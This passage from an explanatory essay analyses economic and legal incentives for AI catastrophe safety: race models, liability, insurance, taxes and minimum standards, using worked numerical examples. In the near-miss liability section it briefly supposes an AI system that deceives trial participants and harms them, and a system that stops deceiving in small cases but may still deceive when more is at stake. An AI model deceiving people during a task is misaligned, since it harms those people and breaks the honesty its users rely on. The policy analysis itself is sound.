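Join, with an even chance of winning: −12 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = −10

Joining is better than staying out if it does not add to the danger, but both companies would prefer that nobody built the AGI. An article about the research (UChicago Harris, 2026) suggests that this may explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster and call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that bound everyone would let each company slow down without falling behind.

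Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few companies, the extra resources can still improve safety, because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical number of companies, extra resources increase the risk. Limiting access to computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many companies but increase it when there are few.

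*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that rivals may race even when the expected value is negative, unless they count ruin as their own loss. But it assumes that safety improves at the same fixed rate for every rival, so it can't show how much any of them would choose to invest in safety. The externality is weaker in models where a disaster mainly hurts the careless developer. *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, treats the risk as personal to developers who skip safety precautions.

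### Would counting the whole risk be enough?

Companies might race dangerously even if each counted all the danger that it added. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of the shared danger from the effect of the prize. Three labs each decide how much compute to spend on capability research. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative danger by at least:

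Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly rate at which labs discount the future.
- κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. It would count the danger to all the labs, and the prize would go to one of them whatever the speed. Gan also calculates what happens if only one of the two problems is removed:

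| What the labs take into account | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A third of the danger each adds, and the prize | 75% |
| All the danger each adds, and the prize | 33% |
| A third of the danger each adds, with no reward for speed | 12% |
| A common rule for all three labs | 6% |

If each lab bore all of the danger it adds instead of a third, the risk would therefore fall by more than half, but it would still be over five times as high as under a common rule. All these figures, including those for the common rule, cover only what the labs themselves could lose, so the best pace for the public could be even slower than under the common rule.

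In this illustrative scenario, Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. That choice largely guarantees that the prize has a big effect. Averaged over the two orders in which the problems can be removed, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and about 44% if it is 25%.

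Safety spending can also lead labs to move faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing labs increase their research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, but only to about 54%.

The models differ on whether one careful company would influence the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to safety can lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, a small step by one lab leads rivals to slow down only if the prize is worth more than a certain multiple of what each lab keeps without winning. That multiple is three with three labs and eight with four. Otherwise the rivals speed up or do not respond.

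Some experimental evidence suggests that bearing the risk does not stop people from racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants often made unsafe choices even when their private risk was highest, and that falling behind drove those choices. People playing a game are a poor proxy for a company with lawyers and a board, but the result fits the prediction that fear of losing matters separately from the size of the private share.

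### Do reputation, customers and staff close the gap?

A very valuable company might have a financial reason to invest in safeguards even if an attack would damage its reputation only slightly. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. Suppose that the developer in the misuse example is worth $1 trillion and that each successful attack lowers its value by 0.2%, or $2 billion. The safeguards prevent one successful attack every 40 years on average, so they would save the company $50 million a year, exactly what they cost. If each attack lowered the company's value by more than 0.2%, the safeguards would be profitable even if the company had no concern for the victims.

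This only works if people find out whose model the attackers used. If they could trace only a quarter of attacks, the fall in value would have to be 0.8% for each traced attack. Mills reports that AI models now show less of how they reach their answers, that their complexity makes real-time auditing very hard, and that close ties to the industry have weakened trust in some independent evaluators. All three make it harder for customers and investors to tell which companies are careful.

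*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this kind of detection in a race model. Two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team that skips safety precautions loses everything if it is found out. A team that becomes 1.5 times as fast by skipping them gets 60% of the market against a careful rival, instead of 50%. The risk of exposure would have to exceed one in six to make skipping them unprofitable, even if the precautions took time but no money.

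Speed may also be worth far more to a company than its reputation for safety. If adding the safeguards delayed a new model by a week and reduced the trillion-dollar developer's value by 0.1%, the loss would be $1 billion, 20 times the safeguards' annual cost. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and leading developers will have to outpace competitors to earn that money back. Customers add pressure both for and against safeguards, because they can switch to downloadable models that are cheaper and that some of them consider safer.

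Companies voluntarily pay for some protection. OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's classifiers both use compute that could have served customers. This is good evidence that their private share is above zero, but it doesn't show whether they spend enough, and they may have been anticipating regulation. Mills also found people, including President Trump, who expect the threat of liability to keep companies careful.

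Employees can push a company to address harm that its customers never notice. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024 and told Mills that current employees have since invited him to speak about AI safety. According to Kokotajlo, staff at AI companies continually debate whether they should stop, but the companies have kept going. Because researchers are scarce, they have real bargaining power if they threaten to leave together, though one who leaves alone may be replaced by someone less worried.

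## What can make an investor count other people's risk?

The most direct way to make a company count harm to other people is to make it pay for that harm, as liability law does. In the invented misuse example, a developer that had to pay for every successful attack would expect to lose the full $1 billion a year. It would then buy response, safeguards and screening, which is also the best set for society. But a court can collect only what the company has, which affects both how much the company spends and what it buys.

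### When a company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it cannot lose more than $100 million. It may also spend too little on the plant's safety.

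In the simplest version, x is spending on care, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident, L is the harm, and A is the company's assets, which are smaller than L:

Society wants to minimise: x + p(x) × L  
The company minimises: x + p(x) × A

Suppose the developer in the misuse example has $5 billion. An attack that does $20 billion of damage costs it only $5 billion, so its expected loss is 0.05 × $5 billion, or $250 million a year:

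| Measure | Cost a year | Developer's benefit | Developer's ratio | Society's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | $50 million | $125 million | 2.5 | 10 |
| Screening | $100 million | $150 million | 1.5 | 6 |
| Monitoring | $40 million | $50 million | 1.25 | 5 |
| Response | $20 million | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |

Response is the best measure for society but worthless to the developer, which would go bankrupt whether an attack did $15 billion of damage or $20 billion. Once the developer has bought safeguards, screening would cost $100 million and save it only another $75 million, so it buys nothing more and leaves $500 million of harm a year. It would need about $6.7 billion in assets before it also paid for screening, and $17 billion before it paid for response.

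The largest AI companies are worth enough to cover the damages from a $20 billion attack. They would become judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what they owe, only in a larger catastrophe, such as one that killed a million people and did $10 trillion of harm. An essay in Noema uses a disaster of this size to argue that a bankrupt company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

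A large company could also put a risky product in a small subsidiary. Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have money and some control over the company, such as its owners. If the $5 billion developer had a parent with $100 billion and courts could make the parent pay, the expected loss would return to $1 billion and response would again rank first.

### Does it help to excuse careful companies?

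Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Shavell found that a judgment-proof company, one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, has a stronger incentive to be careful under negligence, because taking reasonable care removes its liability altogether.

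Suppose a court would expect the $5 billion developer to buy response, safeguards and screening:

Buy all three and owe nothing: $170 million a year  
Buy only safeguards and risk bankruptcy: $50 million + $125 million = $175 million a year

The developer buys all three, including response, which was worth nothing to it under strict liability. If its assets were below $4.8 billion, being negligent would cost it less.

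Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main rule for AI partly for this reason. In one example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of that harm, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stricter regimes, but on these numbers it does so only for the advanced one. Under the basic regime, the developer's expected cost is $60 million, including the 1% chance of losing its $5 billion, so it would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive regime even to escape all liability. Society would want the comprehensive regime, because it lowers expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million.

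Negligence also requires courts to know which precautions are reasonable. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether a lighter car would have been safer. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil uses this comparison in *The case for AI liability* to predict that courts will ask only whether AI companies followed established safety practices. Weil (2025) prefers strict liability because it also rewards companies for finding better precautions.

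Ramakrishnan objects that AI companies do not receive all the benefits of their systems either, so making them pay for all the harm could suppress useful work. Weil's answer is to subsidise the benefits separately. That would be better in principle, but it would work only if governments could identify the benefits well enough to pay for them.

Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, which is a harder problem for both sides. Ramakrishnan considers this a reason to have regulation as well. It also affects rankings, because developers hold much of the evidence on how often their safeguards fail.

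Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary injury law will largely govern frontier AI in the United States for now. The early lawsuits concern individual deaths. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market despite objections from some of the company's safety researchers. Such cases give companies a reason to protect users, but they are a poor guide to how courts would handle a catastrophe.

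Reformers want to make it easier for victims to win. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would hold a developer liable when its AI does something that would be wrongful if a person did it, if neither the user nor any company that modified the AI intended or could have foreseen it. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI systems. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Neither bill alone would give a $5 billion developer a reason to buy response.

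### Charging for near misses

Because no court could collect full damages after a catastrophe, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes charging companies when one nearly happens. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

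Compensation: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million  
Punitive damages: 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, as well as the $100,000.

The $2 billion in damages matches the expected harm only if every deployment like this one leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer can expect to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. A court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, which a $5 billion developer could not pay.

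American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensation. Here the punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. Weil believes that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Weil answers the objection that juries cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe by saying that regulators have to make the same estimate before anyone has seen the system fail. This is a fair reply, but juries may not be able to tell from a single failure whether the chance was 0.2% or 0.02%, and the damages would differ tenfold.

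Companies might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A developer could train its system not to deceive patients without making it less likely to deceive people when more is at stake. A reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and proposes basing the damages on how closely the two risks are correlated. Juries would find that correlation even harder to estimate than the probability. Weil acknowledges that the method also fails if no smaller failures come before a catastrophe.

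Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* offers some support for charging companies more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents. In their theoretical model of products such as self-driving cars, the extra charge can discourage companies from giving the AI too much autonomy. But it cannot fully correct the incentives for research aimed at extreme risks, where they conclude that regulation can do better.

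### What insurers can and cannot see

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay towards a possible catastrophe every year, while it is still solvent. The $5 billion developer would not buy full cover voluntarily, because fairly priced insurance against $20 billion attacks would cost $1 billion a year, and three-quarters of that would cover losses the developer would never have to pay.

If the law required full insurance and the insurer could check the developer's measures, the developer would rank them as society does, because the insurer would lower the premium by $250 million for response alone or $500 million for safeguards alone. If the insurer could not check, the premium would stay at $1 billion whatever the developer did. The developer would then drop even the safeguards it would have bought without insurance, and expected harm would rise from $500 million to $1 billion a year.

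Insurers can verify equipment more easily than behaviour. In Shavell's example, a nuclear company might install a safety device to get a lower premium but neglect to train its operators. An insurer of an AI company could test a safeguard, but would find it harder to know whether staff take alarms seriously at night.

A government could instead require the developer to hold $20 billion in assets. Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that either requirement can exclude companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A small developer whose product earned $3 billion a year could afford the $1 billion of expected harm but might never have $20 billion in assets.

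Insurers have limited assets too. A $10 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt them, so their premiums would reflect only the part they could pay. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from companies' liability policies. Weil would require developers to have more cover as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, and would let them deploy the model only if they found an insurer or raised enough capital themselves. If insurers refused cover, this rule would in effect ban deployment by all but the richest companies.

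*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised the cost of insuring them by more than the extra safety was worth.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with the insurance problem for nuclear power in the United States by capping liability. Reactor operators must insure themselves up to a limit and share part of the cost of a large accident through a common pool. The public in effect bears any harm above the cap. Weil argues that this is a poor model for AI because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, whereas regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe. A cap also weakens incentives just as limited assets do. With a $5 billion cap, even the richest developer would gain nothing from investing in response.

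If one leading AI company could not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, a proposal in Lawfare would make the other leading companies, instead of the public, cover the rest. In the misuse example, they would pay $15 billion after an attack, or $10 billion if the developer had bought response. This would give them a reason to press the developer to buy response, or even to pay for it themselves.

The developer's own incentives would improve only if safer companies paid smaller shares. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests setting each share by riskiness, as US deposit insurance does for banks, using a formula based on inputs such as compute and revenue. But these inputs measure a company's size better than how careful it is. A developer that halved its safeguards' failure rate with the same compute and revenue would pay the same share unless the formula also included test results.

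### Taxes and optimistic developers

A tax equal to the expected harm to others could make the developer count that harm without waiting for an attack. The $5 billion developer already expects to lose $250 million a year, so the tax would start at $750 million. Response would lower the tax by $250 million. Safeguards would lower it by $375 million and also cut the developer's own expected losses by $125 million. The developer would then benefit as much from each measure as society does.

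The regulator would have to know how much each measure reduces the risk. Weil points out that carbon taxes are easier because the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide is relatively well understood. A tax on compute would be simpler to collect but would not reward safeguards, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same number of chips. It could even discourage safety work by making monitoring like OpenAI's more expensive, unless the tax exempted it.

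If harm is taxed only after it happens, the government doesn't have to predict it, but the developer still does. Suppose the developer could pay any bill but thinks expected harm is $100 million a year when it is really $1 billion. It would pay $20 million for response, which it would value at $25 million, but it would reject safeguards, which would cost $50 million and seem to save only another $37.5 million. A developer that expected no harm would buy neither, however high the tax.

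Guerreiro and colleagues study this problem in a model where a developer can first test its AI on a limited number of users. Testing on more people makes it more likely that the test reveals the risks, but it also exposes more people to them. The best number of test users, up to a maximum of κ, is:

κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1/(1 − α))

- N is the number of potential users.
- κ is the number of test users that guarantees an informative result.
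- α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the chance of learning something rises with the number of test users.
- Λ is the expected future benefit of the information divided by the cost of exposing people now.

With 100 million potential users, κ at 1 million, α at 0.5 and Λ at 1%, the best test has 250,000 users. An optimistic developer expects good results and little harm, so it uses a higher Λ. With Λ at 1.5%, it would want to test on about 560,000 users.

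An ordinary tax per user cannot correct this, because a rate that leads one developer to choose 250,000 users will lead a more optimistic one to choose more. The regulator cannot adjust the rate for each developer's beliefs either, because developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A tax can still control the final decision after testing, because the regulator can take all the revenue from an AI found to be harmful. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that it is better to limit the number of test users and then approve or withdraw the AI based on the results.

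Weil, by contrast, argues that liability has the advantage of working even when people disagree about the risk. Legislators can indeed agree that companies should pay for any harm they cause without agreeing on how much harm to expect. But liability does not make a company afraid of being sued if the company thinks the risk is low. Weil's proposal to require insurance is a better answer, because the premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the company's.

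The case for requiring approval also depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk, because Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by society's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator shares. Testing in stages also works only if someone can withdraw the AI afterwards. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so the regulator would have to decide before release. When developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the danger, charging developers for the harm their AI actually causes works well, provided they can pay.

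### When a minimum standard backfires

A government can also simply require certain measures. The difficulty is deciding whom to regulate, because one company usually builds a model and others adapt it. In the model of Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a model maker adds some safety and a specialist adds more. In one of their examples, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of what it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the results are:

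| Minimum standard | Model maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Model must reach 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A standard of 0.49 for the specialist alone lowers safety, because the model maker can stop investing and rely on the law to make the specialist invest. This can happen only if the standard is below the level the companies would have reached without it. Standards for both companies double safety and raise both companies' profits. The companies would not reach this result on their own, because the specialist would gain by cutting back once the model maker had invested.

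*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no such backfiring. Total safety investment never falls, whether the minimum applies to the model's provider or to the companies that use it, and a very weak standard changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events also matters, because Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates fees and can therefore recover part of what a safer model saves its customers. The model maker in the table has already agreed on its share of the revenue, so it gains nothing by making the specialist's work cheaper.

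Weak standards that apply only to specialists are therefore most dangerous where long-term contracts fix how companies share revenue. The Future of Life Institute says developers also routinely use contracts to pass liability to companies with limited ability to test or protect the underlying model.

Strict standards have a different drawback in Tsoy's model. Because they lower profits, customers may stop using the AI model or the provider may leave the market. Like standards, fines for accidents raise safety investment but lower profits. Subsidies raise both but cost public money. Subsidising customers' safety training increases total safety investment if they already do some, but if they do none, the subsidy should go to the provider. These results assume perfect enforcement and, like the rest of Tsoy's model, do not cover catastrophes.

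A standard also lets the developer ignore any harm that remains. Suppose the law requires response, safeguards and screening, at a cost of $170 million a year, but the developer pays nothing for the remaining $150 million of harm. A product worth $300 million a year would still earn the developer $130 million, although society would lose $20 million. Adding a charge for the remaining harm would stop the developer from selling the product.

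The European Union relies more on rules that apply before release, such as the AI Act's bans and provisions for supervised testing, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. The United States has relied more on lawsuits and existing consumer law after harm occurs. California's law, which holds developers to their own safety frameworks, falls between the two.

### What the public has to buy

A government may do better to pay for some measures itself because they are worth so little to any one company. If the $5 billion developer has bought safeguards, a government can avoid another $125 million of harm a year by adding response for $20 million. It can then avoid a further $225 million a year by adding screening for $100 million.

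Public spending can also replace private spending. Spending on response doesn't affect whether the developer pays for safeguards, because it saves the developer nothing. Screening affects that decision by lowering the developer's expected loss from $250 million to $100 million. Safeguards would then save the developer only $50 million, exactly what they cost. If the developer stopped paying for them, expected harm with response and screening in place would be $300 million a year instead of $150 million. The government should therefore legally require safeguards before it pays for screening.

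Public money could also fund research that every company can use. Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy but also recommends prizes, subsidies and direct government funding for safety research, because the company that pays for a discovery may get only a small part of its value.

### Paying people for the risk they bear

A developer could respect the interests of people who never chose to be exposed to a risk by paying them in advance. At $10 million per statistical life, a 1-in-100,000 annual risk of death is worth $100 per person a year. A developer that exposed a million people to this risk would pay them $100 million a year, and would save $50 million a year by halving the risk.

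This would work like a tax whose revenue goes to the people in danger. It would not be consent, because $100 is an average and some people would refuse it. If everyone had to agree, one person could block a product that a million others wanted, so in practice a government would have to decide for everyone.

Compensating victims after the event protects them but does not necessarily make anyone more careful. Some American states have funds for people injured by drivers who cannot pay, and a government could set up a similar fund for AI. If taxpayers financed it, or every developer paid the same fee, no developer would save money by reducing its own risk. Weil raises the possibility of a catastrophe bad enough to stop the courts from working, in which case victims could not rely on being paid.
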